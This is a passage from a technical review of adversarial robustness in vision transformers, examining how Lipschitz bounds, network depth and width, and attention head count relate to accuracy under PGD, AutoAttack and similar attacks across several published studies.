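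In practice, SpecFormer relies only on the idea that smaller singular values make attention less sensitive. It adds to the training loss the squared largest singular value of every query, key and value matrix, for each head in each layer. It estimates these values by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The penalty does not cover the feed-forward layers, although they also contribute to the network's Lipschitz constant.

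Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small transformers from ImageNet weights for 40 epochs. After adversarial training, they attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives each model's accuracy under this attack as a percentage.

| Model | Dataset | Plain | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | CIFAR-10 | 35.49 | 31.90 |
| ViT-S | CIFAR-100 | 12.89 | 13.54 |
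| ViT-S | Imagenette | 62.40 | 67.00 |
| DeiT-Ti | CIFAR-10 | 38.74 | 51.10 |
| DeiT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | 17.40 | 18.21 |
| DeiT-Ti | Imagenette | 41.40 | 46.00 |
| ConViT-Ti | CIFAR-10 | 33.63 | 41.58 |
| ConViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | 17.24 | 16.78 |
| ConViT-Ti | Imagenette | 43.60 | 46.20 |

The published gain over the best competing method in each row averages 2.58 points. More than half of it comes from DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, and without that row the average is about 1.4. That model also gained 8.3 points on unaltered images, so the penalty probably improved its training in general.

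With normal training, the average gains were 2.79 points under FGSM and 2.89 under two-step PGD, both at 2/255. These attacks are weak, and the results again varied widely. On Imagenette, SpecFormer beat the best competitor by 13.6 points with ViT-S but lost to it by 12.2 with ConViT-Ti. Hu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which they list as a limitation.

### Stacking blocks

When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. When the outputs of two functions are added, their constants add, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) sets out for transformers. In a residual connection, the unchanged input contributes a constant of 1, so if the sublayer has a constant of 0.5, the sum has a constant of at most 1.5.

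With two such sublayers per block, the bound is 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000, for 12 blocks and 1.5⁴⁸, or about 280 million, for 24 blocks. With a margin of 5, the certified l2 radius falls from about 0.0002 at 12 blocks to about 0.00000001 at 24. The value of 0.5 is optimistic compared with the attention bounds above. Using 4,700 for each of 12 attention sublayers gives a product of about 10⁴⁴.

The real sensitivity is far lower than the product of the layers' constants, partly because a network can reach that product only if each layer's most sensitive direction lines up with the next one's. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged.

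The sum in a residual connection is pessimistic for a similar reason. A change grows by that much only if the sublayer pushes it further in the direction it already has. If the sublayer's response is at right angles to the change, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 instead of 1.5. The total growth is then about 15 instead of 17,000 over 24 sublayers, and about 210 instead of 280 million over 48. A sublayer can even cancel part of the change. Each layer's constant also describes its worst input, which the layers below may never produce. Computing the exact constant of a feed-forward network is NP-hard, as Castin and colleagues note, so for large models nobody knows how large the overestimate is.

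The exponential growth with depth also depends on how the network scales its sublayers. *LipsFormer* (2023) multiplies the output of each residual block by 1/M, where M is the number of residual blocks in the whole network. If κ is the largest constant of any of them, the product is at most

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ

At κ = 0.5, this is 1.65 for any depth. Despite the small constant, an adversarially trained LipsFormer version of ViT-S reached only 27.50 per cent robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in a comparison by Hu and colleagues, eight points below the plain ViT-S. They suggest that overly strict constraints limit what the model can express.

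Kim and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance in character-level language modelling. With eight layers, standard attention had a test loss of 1.017, compared with 1.079 for their distance-based attention after they rescaled every layer to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. The rescaled model reached 1.029 with 16 layers, so the extra depth removed most of the difference.

Recent work either limits the Lipschitz constant during training or changes the architecture. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* proves that its form of attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for inputs of unit norm, where norms are based on root mean squares. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) instead starts from ShiftViT, which replaces attention with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. It reports the best certified robustness so far for transformer-based architectures.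 Since the model has no softmax attention, this result cannot show how many heads a standard transformer should have.

### Layers as steps of a differential equation

Wang and Ruan take another approach to depth. A residual layer computes x + F(x), which is one step of Euler's method for numerically solving the differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t). The layers then correspond to moments in time, and the attack changes the starting point.

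For a small initial change of length ε, the change at the final layer is at most about

ε · exp( ∫ σ(t) dt )

where σ(t) is the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For separate layers the integral becomes a sum. This limit is never smaller than the product from the last section, because 1 + σ ≤ e^σ. With 24 sublayers at 0.5, it gives e¹² or about 163,000, ten times the product.

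Wang and Ruan conclude that one network is more robust than another if σ is smaller at every layer. Their proof does not establish this, because it compares only the upper limits for the two networks and leaves out their margins. They acknowledge that the approximation needs deep networks and small perturbations.

To test the theory, they trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared them with versions in which one-dimensional convolutions replace attention. None of the models had adversarial training. The smallest models have a width of 128, so σ could be calculated exactly. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and an l2 budget of 2, on images enlarged to 224 pixels. The last column is the mean σ times the depth, which approximates the exponent in the bound.

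| Mixing of tokens | Depth | Heads or kernels | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Mean σ | Depth × mean σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 | 1 | 81.9 | 39.7 | 10.45 | 42 |
| Attention | 4 | 4 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 18.18 | 73 |
| Convolution | 4 | 1 | 84.9 | 49.2 | 9.25 | 37 |
| Convolution | 4 | 4 | 85.2 | 49.2 | 9.19 | 37 |
| Attention | 8 | 1 | 83.6 | 44.2 | 7.17 | 57 |
| Attention | 8 | 4 | 83.4 | 46.3 | 10.03 | 80 |
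| Convolution | 8 | 1 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 6.41 | 51 |
| Convolution | 8 | 4 | 86.0 | 51.5 | 6.66 | 53 |

Wang and Ruan see a general match with the theory, since the models with the lowest mean σ are the most robust. But the bound depends on the sum over layers, which rises with depth in all four pairs, even though accuracy under attack also rises. The results for head count go against the theory too. At both depths, models with four heads have a higher σ than models with one, yet they are one to two points more accurate under PGD.

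Wang and Ruan base their claim that the first and last layers matter most on the same small models. In those models, σ was much higher in the first and last layers than in the layers between, so the outer layers contribute most to the exponent. Wang and Ruan did not change the outer layers alone to test whether that changed robustness.

The abstract also states that attention helps against weak attacks such as FGSM but hurts against stronger ones such as PGD. The evidence for the PGD claim is the table above, where convolution leads by 5 to 10 points. Convolution also leads by 2 to 3 points on clean images, so better training may explain part of its lead under PGD.

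The larger models, with a width of 512, show the opposite under PGD. Among the medium-sized models with the smaller patches, those with attention had about 41.5 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 26 to 27 per cent under seven-step PGD, both at an l-infinity budget of about 2/255. The convolutional versions had 34 to 36 per cent under FGSM and 19 to 21 per cent under PGD. They mostly did better only under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small l2 change that causes an error, with 5 to 9 per cent against about 5 per cent for the models with attention. Wang and Ruan count seven-step PGD as a weak attack. Since both the width and the number of steps differ between the two sets of models, the claim that attention hurts under PGD holds only for the very small ones.

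Ranking these larger models by an estimated upper limit on σ gave the correct order of robustness in most cases under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not under PGD. The limit was also lower for models with 32-pixel patches, which were more robust under every attack. This pattern held with convolution as well as attention, so the advantage cannot come only from the way softmax depends on the number of tokens.

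### Depth and width in plain networks

Researchers can derive more about how sensitivity depends on network size when the network has no attention or residual connections. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies perturbation stability in fully connected ReLU networks. This measure is the average change in the output, to first order, when the image moves in a random direction within an l2 distance of ε. A larger value means less stability.

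Their main theorem assumes lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their random starting values. Up to a constant, perturbation stability divided by ε is then at most

( √(L³D/d) · e^(−D/L³) + √(o/d) ) · γ^(L−2)

for depth L, width D, d input values and o outputs. The number γ compares the typical size of the starting weights with √(2/D), the size in the common He initialisation.

As the width D increases, the first term of the bound rises until D = L³/2, where L is the number of layers, and then falls. The peak is at a width of 32 for 4 layers and 500 for 10 layers. Well beyond the peak, the first term vanishes and width no longer affects the bound.

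The effect of depth on the bound depends on γ. With He initialisation, γ is 1 and depth increases the bound through L³. With LeCun initialisation, whose weights are smaller, γ is 0.71, so every two extra layers halve the bound. But a smaller bound does not necessarily make the network harder to fool, because the smaller weights shrink the signal as well as the perturbation. If all class scores shrink together, so does the margin between them. Zhu and colleagues note that this loss of signal makes deep networks hard to train.

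The experiments used fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. On MNIST, instability first rose and then fell with width at all five depths tested. Adding layers increased instability under He initialisation and reduced it under LeCun initialisation, as the theory predicts. For two-layer networks whose weights move far from their starting values, more width always reduced instability, both in theory and in the experiments.

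However, an attacker looks for the worst direction rather than a random one. With d input values, the average effect of a random l2 step on a single output is smaller than that of the worst step by a factor of roughly √d, which is about 390 for a 224×224 colour image. A design change could reduce the average effect without changing the worst-case effect. Vision transformers also have residual connections and layer normalisation, which keep the signal from shrinking or growing as γ describes, so the predicted effect of initialisation does not directly apply to them.

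## Do deeper vision transformers resist attacks better?

For feed-forward networks with fixed weight norms, the upper bounds on the gap between training and test robustness grow with depth L as L^1.5 times a product over layers, so deeper networks can have a larger gap. The layers' Lipschitz constants also multiply, which raises the limit on how much a deeper network can magnify a small change to an image.

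Robust test accuracy could still rise with depth if extra blocks lower the training error by more than they widen the gap between training and test error. Testing this requires models that differ only in the number of blocks, and few published pairs come close.

### Early results for normally trained models

In 2021, Shao and colleagues concluded that adding layers to a pure vision transformer did not reliably make it more robust, but that adding transformer blocks helped in hybrid models. These models place another module in front of the transformer to pick up local detail such as edges. The study's main hybrid was T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches into tokens in several steps before the first transformer block.

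The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent under l-infinity attacks. Swin computes attention inside small windows and shrinks the token grid in four stages. Shao and colleagues added it in the 2022 version of their paper.

| Model | Blocks | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | Other differences within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 8 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 24.6 | 6.0 | MLP size, source of the weights |
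| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 14 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | width 384 against 512 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 24 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 | 12.3 | 0.3 | |
| Swin-T | 12 | 78.8 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.1 | none in width or heads |
| Swin-S | 24 | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 12.4 | 0.1 | |

The conclusion about hybrids is based on the two T2T models. The 2021 version describes the larger one as the smaller one with ten more blocks, but its tokens are also a third longer and it has 64 million parameters instead of 22 million. Its lead of 8 to 11 points at the smallest budget could come from any of these changes.

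Shao and colleagues suggest that the module in front of the transformer blocks learns fine local patterns that attackers can exploit, and that adding blocks reduces the model's reliance on those patterns. In 2022 they tested this by keeping only the high-frequency part of each PGD perturbation, its finest detail. At a budget of 0.001, T2T-ViT-24 had 58.3 per cent accuracy and T2T-ViT-14 had 49.6. But among the pure transformers, the 8-block model had 70.8 per cent accuracy in the same test and the 12-block model had 66.3, so extra blocks do not always make a model less sensitive to fine detail.

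The pure transformers ViT-S and ViT-B have the same width, so they are a better test of depth. However, Shao and colleagues took the weights of ViT-B from its original developers and those of ViT-S from an open-source library, so the training probably differed too. Differences in training can affect robustness far more than four extra blocks. The 2022 version includes four models with 12 blocks and a width of 768, and their accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 ranges from 20.4 per cent for DeiT-B to 59.8 per cent for a ViT-B trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The 8-block model's lead of 8.3 points is small compared with this range of 39 points, so it is weak evidence that greater depth reduces robustness.

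Swin-T and Swin-S come closest to a pure depth comparison. Swin-S has 12 more blocks, all in the third stage, and the widths and head counts match. It scores about 6.5 points higher under PGD at both budgets but only 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack at 0.001, a difference within the sampling error for 1,000 images. Wang and Ruan's small CIFAR-10 models also did better under PGD with 8 blocks than with 4.

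The two versions of Shao and colleagues' paper also report robustness differently. The 2021 version gives attack success rates, which count images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The 2022 version gives robust accuracies equal to 100 minus those rates, which is valid only if the model classified every sampled image correctly before the attack. A correction would not change the order within each pair, because the model with the higher robust accuracy also has the higher clean accuracy.

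### Different attacks favour different depths

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether more attention blocks improve robustness. They attacked normally trained models using ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly, with 1,000 images for most attacks and 100 for the l0 attack, which changes as few pixels as possible. The table lists the models that each attack fooled least often. The hybrids are the two T2T models and TNT-S, which has 12 blocks and a small transformer inside each patch.

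| Norm | Attack | Budget | Fooled least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | JSMA | not fixed | none (every attack succeeded) |
| l1 | PGD | 400 | ViT-L (24 blocks), T2T-ViT-24, TNT-S |
| l2 | PGD | 2 | the hybrids |
| l2 | Carlini–Wagner | not fixed | ViT-L |
| l-infinity | PGD | 1/255 | ViT-S (8 blocks) |
| l-infinity | AutoAttack | average of 1, 2 and 4/255 | ViT-S |
| l-infinity | FGSM | 1/255 | the hybrids |
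| l-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 8/255 | ViT-B (12 blocks), ViT-L |
| l-infinity | RayS, without gradients | 8/255 | T2T-ViT-24 |

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. Deeper models tend to do better under the l1 attack and both Carlini–Wagner attacks, but ViT-L is also a third wider than ViT-B, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. Only ViT-S, with 8 blocks, and ViT-B, with 12, have the same width. Under l-infinity attacks, ViT-S resists PGD and AutoAttack better, while ViT-B resists Carlini–Wagner better. This ViT-B has different weights from the one Shao and colleagues tested, because its clean accuracy is 81.8 per cent and theirs was 75.7. The advantage of ViT-S under PGD and AutoAttack therefore does not depend on one badly trained ViT-B.

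Aldahdooh and colleagues present most success rates only in charts, but they give figures for an attack that mixes an image's colour channels with fixed random weights. It fooled ViT-S on 22.6 per cent of images, ViT-B on 15.2 and ViT-L on 12.5. It also fooled the deeper of the two T2T models less often, with 7.1 per cent for 24 blocks and 10.1 for 14. The attack does not search for a model's weak points, so it measures tolerance of altered colours more than resistance to an adversary.

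They also report errors on attacked images after a denoising filter was applied. PGD at 4/255 fooled both ViT-S and ViT-B on more than 99 per cent of images. After denoising, the error fell to 43.8 per cent for ViT-S and 35.9 per cent for ViT-B, which favours the deeper model. When the attacker took possible filters into account, the error was 77.7 per cent for ViT-S and 86.4 per cent for ViT-B, so the shallower model again did better.

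Transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another, worked less well within a family as the models grew. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to the added attention blocks, but the models also grew wider, except from ViT-S to ViT-B.

### Depth after adversarial training

In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained Swin-T and Swin-S as part of a larger comparison of training methods. If they used the standard configurations, the two models again differ only in Swin-S's 12 extra blocks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, with Swin-T first. The l-infinity budget during training was 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

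| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.98 → 44.88 | 22.10 → 23.94 | 71.80 → 73.80 |
| With random dropping of attention and masking of perturbations | 45.31 → 46.17 | 24.35 → 25.21 | 71.20 → 74.80 |
| SAFER | 49.01 → 50.10 | 25.51 → 26.40 | 72.69 → 78.00 |

The deeper model does better in eight of the nine comparisons, by 1.7 points on average over all nine. The differences on the two CIFAR datasets are between −1.1 and 1.8 points, and Imagenette accounts for most of the average gain. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and report the lowest accuracy but not the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

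The extra blocks also raise the parameter count from 28 to 50 million, and a wider Swin-T of that size might have gained just as much. These results therefore suggest that adding blocks does no harm and may help a little, but not that depth is the best use of the extra parameters. They also don't test the bounds, because they include accuracies only on test images.

### Which layers overfit

SAFER itself is a method for reducing robust overfitting by training only a few layers. Gopal and colleagues start from a bound that earlier researchers derived for SAM. With high probability,

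test loss − training loss ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of [ loss(w + v) − loss(w) ] + h

Here w stands for the weights, v is a change to them of length at most ρ, and h grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². The maximum is called the sharpness. If it is large, a small change in the weights can raise the training loss a lot.

Gopal and colleagues apply this idea to the adversarial loss, one layer at a time. For a small ρ, the loss can rise by about ρ times the length of its gradient with respect to that layer's weights, so a single backward pass gives a score for every layer. This score is only a rough guide to overfitting, since a layer with more weights can have a longer gradient just because the gradient has more entries.

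The method first trains the whole network on adversarial examples. It then freezes all but the highest-scoring layers, trains those layers with SAM, and selects the layers again every ten epochs. Tuning two of 36 layers worked best for both DeiT-Ti and ViT-S.

According to the supplement to *SAFER* (2025), the five sharpest layers of DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10 are numbers 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16. If the layers are numbered in network order, with three per block, these lie in blocks 3 to 6. In ViT-S, which also has 12 blocks, the five sharpest layers are spread from block 2 to block 9. The ranking hardly changes between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but differs between models, so overfitting does not occur at a fixed depth. Wang and Ruan singled out the first and last layers instead, but they measured sensitivity to the image in normally trained models.

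The next table compares three ways of training on CIFAR-10. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Layers tuned | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | all, with SAM | 54.45 | 45.12 |
| DeiT-Ti | a few at random | 65.46 | 45.38 |
| DeiT-Ti | a few with the highest sharpness | 68.50 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | all, with SAM | 52.10 | 48.11 |
| ViT-S | a few at random | 64.35 | 46.19 |
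| ViT-S | a few with the highest sharpness | 68.89 | 50.12 |

Tuning a few random layers adds 11 to 12 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it adds almost nothing for DeiT-Ti and costs ViT-S 2 points. Much of the PGD gain therefore probably comes from PGD failing to find successful attacks. Gopal and colleagues found that 100 PGD steps did little more damage than 20, but extra steps do not fix the problems with PGD's loss and step size that Croce and Hein identified. The AutoAttack gains from selecting the layers, 5 points for DeiT-Ti and 2 for ViT-S, are better evidence that the choice of layers matters.

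Even the AutoAttack figures need some care. The supplement gives the DeiT-Ti baseline an accuracy of 24.79 per cent under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but its reported accuracy under all four is 45.12 per cent. At the same budget, accuracy under all four attacks cannot be higher than accuracy under any one of them. A larger budget for FAB would explain the difference, but the supplement does not state one.

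The best evidence on overfitting comes from longer training runs, in which Gopal and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. Robust accuracy declined when they trained all layers with SAM, but kept improving when they switched to SAFER after 50 epochs. Keeping the choice of layers fixed reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.12 to 47.53 per cent, which suggests that different layers overfit at different times.

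A frozen layer still processes every image, unlike a removed one, so SAFER gives no direct evidence that a shallower transformer would overfit less.

In the same comparison, methods for choosing layers in convolutional networks did not work for transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* reports that its method, which also fine-tunes selected layers, improves clean accuracy and robustness by over 2 per cent. In Gopal and colleagues' tests, CLAT raised PGD accuracy from 53.63 to 55.37 per cent for the convolutional ResNet-18 but lowered it from 48.10 to 46.29 per cent for the transformer DeiT-Ti.

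### Depth against width in convolutional networks

A convolutional network usually has several stages, each with a smaller grid and more channels than the one before. According to *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that making the last stage of a WideResNet shallower or narrower lowered its Lipschitz constant and improved its robustness. Other researchers found no clear relationship between robustness and depth or width.

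Peng and colleagues looked for a more general rule. They generated random networks with three to six stages and about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50, and trained them on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training. For each network with n stages they calculated

width-to-depth ratio = average of Wᵢ / Dᵢ over stages 1 to n − 1

where Dᵢ is the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ is the number of channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions. They left out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness.

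Accuracy under PGD attack fell as the ratio of width to depth rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. Ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 were common to the most robust tenth of the networks at all three attack budgets (2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, which gives an average ratio of 32. The parameter count grows roughly with depth times width squared, so lowering the ratio to 10 at the same size means making the network about a third narrower and slightly more than twice as deep.

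This rule, together with changes to the input layer, the residual blocks and the activation function, raised ResNet-101's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 39.78 to 46.26 per cent. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the ratio. Still, the random networks show that, for a fixed number of parameters, depth can improve robustness more than width does, at least in convolutional networks.

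The range of 7.5 to 13.5 does not apply to a standard vision transformer, which has only one stage. When n is 1, the formula averages over no stages and divides by zero. A standard vision transformer also has no wide last stage to shrink, because all its blocks have the same width.

Dividing a transformer's width by its depth gives 16 for ViT-Ti, 32 for ViT-S and 64 for ViT-B. A transformer with a ratio of 10 and as many weights as ViT-B would need about 41 blocks of width 414. But these ratios do not measure the same thing as Peng and colleagues' ratio, which takes width from the number of channels in the narrow middle of a ResNet-50 block. That block's output is four times wider than its middle, whereas the middle of a transformer's feed-forward layer is usually four times wider than its output.

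A convolutional network needs many layers, or a coarser grid, to relate distant parts of an image, because a 3 × 3 convolution combines only neighbouring positions. A transformer can relate distant parts in its first block, through attention. If part of the benefit of depth in convolutional networks comes from relating distant parts, a transformer has less to gain from extra blocks.

Swin has stages, so it has a ratio, which is about 69 for Swin-T and 55 for Swin-S. Swin-S is deeper, has the lower ratio, and is usually slightly more robust, which matches the pattern in convolutional networks. However, both ratios are far outside the recommended range, and the two models also differ in size.

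## Does the number or size of attention heads matter?

Comparing the standard models reveals little about the effect of attention heads, because width grows in proportion to head count from ViT-Ti to ViT-B. To isolate that effect, experimenters have to break this proportionality, and their results depend on how they do it.

### What a test holds constant

There are three ways to go from 12 heads to 24 in ViT-B:

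| Change to ViT-B | D | H | d_h | Weights in the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 12 | 64 | 84.9M |
| Split the same width among more heads | 768 | 24 | 32 | 84.9M |
| Add heads of the same size, keep the width | 768 | 24 | 64 | 113.2M |
| Add heads of the same size, widen the model to match | 1,536 | 24 | 64 | 339.7M |

Splitting a fixed width into more heads also makes each head smaller, so either change could explain an improvement in robustness. Keeping the head dimension at 64 avoids this problem, but adding heads then gives the model at least a third more weights.

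A block with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each computes 12 weighted averages for every token. Using 24 heads of 32 dimensions instead gives 24 averages, so a token can receive information from more places at once. But each head's attention scores then depend on at most 32 directions in the token vectors instead of 64, which leaves less information for choosing the weights.

The earlier bounds on clean generalisation and worst-case sensitivity mostly favour fewer heads, but a recent theorem about adversarial training slightly favours small heads.

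### A theorem about one signal patch

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies a very small transformer during adversarial training. Overfitting is benign when a model fits its training images completely, including the noise, and still classifies new images well.

Each artificial image in the theorem has N tokens of length d. One token carries the signal, which is the vector μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These two vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. All other tokens are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_p, at right angles to both signals. This is a crude model of a photograph in which one patch shows the object and the rest is background. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise token:

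SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p √d)

The attacker may move every token by an l2 distance of up to τ.

The transformer has a single attention head. It averages the head's outputs over all tokens and uses a fixed vector to turn the average into one score. Training adjusts only the query, key and value matrices, using the worst possible perturbation of each image at every step. The model has no residual connections or layer normalisation, and it doesn't divide the attention scores by √d_h.

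Under conditions discussed below, the robust training loss falls to any chosen target with high probability, and

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where C is an unspecified positive constant. The last factor is 1 without an attack, 0.64 at τ = 0.2‖μ‖ and 0.25 at τ = 0.5‖μ‖. If C · d · SNR² were 10, the bound on the error would be 0.005 per cent without an attack, 0.17 per cent at 0.2 and 8.2 per cent at 0.5.

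By the definition of SNR, d · SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ_p², so the exponent simplifies to −C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ_p². The attack in effect shortens the signal by τ, and the model makes an error when the noise outweighs the remaining signal. For a given signal and noise level, the bound contains no design parameter. The head dimension matters only because it affects how training proceeds.

### Trained attention, uniform attention and failure

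The theorem distinguishes three ranges of the attack budget. Here n is the number of training images.

| Budget τ | What attention does | Condition on the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h | Learns to focus on the signal token | n · SNR² at least a constant | Error bound holds |
| From there to the order of ‖μ‖ | Stays close to uniform | n · SNR² at least of order 1/(target loss) | Error bound holds, but training takes N times as many steps |
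| ‖μ‖ or more | – | – | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25 per cent |

At small perturbation budgets, as the value matrix aligns with the signal, the gradient shifts more attention to the signal token, which in turn improves the value matrix. At moderate budgets, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise in the attention updates, so every token keeps a weight of about 1/N. Averaging with fixed weights is linear, so the transformer becomes a linear classifier. It can still learn the task, but it needs more data or a clearer signal.

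*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* also reports training runs at three perturbation budgets, with two tokens per image, 25 training images and a head dimension of 512. At τ = 0.02‖μ‖, attention concentrated almost entirely on the signal token. At τ = 0.1‖μ‖, the training loss still fell to zero, but attention remained spread out and the value matrix grew the most. At τ = 0.5‖μ‖, the training loss did not fall.

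The failure at 0.5 comes well before the theorem's limit of 1 because of the geometry of the two signals. They are equally long and at right angles, so the midpoint between them is only 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with that budget can move either signal to the midpoint. Since the noise looks the same in both classes, any classifier then has a robust error of at least 50 per cent. For the error bound to hold, the constant hidden in "the order of ‖μ‖" must therefore be below 0.71.

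The limit is even lower with uniform attention. Only one token carries the signal, but the attacker can shift all N tokens, so even the best linear classifier fails once τ exceeds ‖μ‖/(√2 N). This limit is 0.35‖μ‖ for two tokens, which is consistent with the failed run at 0.5, and 0.044‖μ‖ for 16 tokens. The theorem treats N as a constant, so its notation doesn't show this dependence on the token count.

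### What the theorem implies for head size

The boundary between trained and uniform attention scales as ‖μ‖/log d_h, so smaller heads should keep attention trainable under slightly stronger attacks. If the unknown constant stayed the same, reducing the head dimension from 64 to 32 would raise the boundary by 20 per cent (log 64 / log 32 = 6/5).

That constant could matter more than the logarithm. In the runs with d_h = 512, a constant of 1 would put the boundary at 0.16‖μ‖, but attention already failed to focus at 0.1‖μ‖. So the constant must have been below about 0.6 in those runs, and there is no evidence that it would be the same for another head size.

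The theorem also assumes enormous heads. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

d_h ≥ max(SNR⁴, SNR⁻⁴) · n² / (target loss)²

d ≥ n² · d_h / (target loss)²

With 1,000 training images, a target loss of 0.1 and an SNR of 1, the head dimension would have to be about 100 million and the token length about 10¹⁶. ViT-B has a head dimension of 64 and a token length of 768. Halving a head dimension of 100 million would raise the boundary by only 4 per cent.

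These conditions also rule out the usual convention D = H × d_h. In the example, the token length is 100 million times the head dimension, so a model following the convention would need 100 million heads. The paper extends the result to a fixed number of heads, H, by adding their outputs. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices of the original size, so the extension covers adding heads of the same size rather than splitting a fixed width among them. Early in training all outputs are close to zero, so the paper argues that making the total output about H times larger hardly affects the gradients and that every head learns as a single head would. The conclusions do not change with H, so the theorem predicts neither benefit nor harm from adding heads.

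The paper's other experiments varied the training set size n from 2 to 22 images and the SNR from 0.16 to 16. They used artificial images of 16 tokens, a head dimension of 128 and a budget of 0.05‖μ‖. A curve of constant n · SNR² separated high from low test accuracy, as the theorem predicts, even though the head dimension was far too small for the theorem to apply.

For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the paper scaled every image to an l2 length of 5 and added Gaussian noise to set the signal-to-noise ratio. The training sets had 1,000 to 6,000 images for MNIST, 1,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The attack was APGD, the adaptive version of PGD from AutoAttack. Clean and robust accuracy rose with more training images and less noise. The same happened with a pretrained ViT-B when only the query, key and value matrices of its last attention layer were trained.

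Almost any classifier improves with more and cleaner data, so the results on real images are weak evidence for this theorem. They are no evidence about the effect of heads, because no experiment varied the number of heads or their dimension while keeping the rest fixed.

### One to twelve heads under PGD

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) ran a much more direct test in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. They trained DeiT-Ti on ImageNet with six different head counts and kept the width at 192. They trained the models only on unperturbed images and attacked them with FGSM and five-step PGD, with a maximum change that was probably one brightness step (1/255). The table gives accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which is an error score for images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, so lower is better.

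| Heads | d_h | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 69.0 | 17.6 | 4.3 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 96 | 71.7 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 48 | 73.1 | 22.8 | 7.1 | 69.0 |
| 6 | 32 | 73.4 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 |
| 12 | 16 | 73.5 | 24.7 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

Every measure improves up to eight heads and gets slightly worse at twelve. Mao and colleagues saw the same peak on three further test sets: naturally difficult photographs, artistic renderings and sketches.

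Better general accuracy accounts for only part of the gain under attack, since PGD accuracy also rose as a share of clean accuracy, from 6 per cent with one head to 11 per cent with eight. The standard DeiT-Ti, which has three heads, scored 72.2 per cent on clean images, 22.3 per cent under FGSM and 6.2 per cent under PGD. Going from three heads to eight added 1.7, 2.9 and 2.0 points respectively.

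The decline from eight heads to twelve is too small to establish which number is best. The two models differ by 0.2 points in PGD accuracy, and an accuracy of 8 per cent on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.12 points. Training the same model twice could easily produce a difference of that size, and Mao and colleagues report only one result per head count. The disadvantage of using only one or two heads is much clearer.

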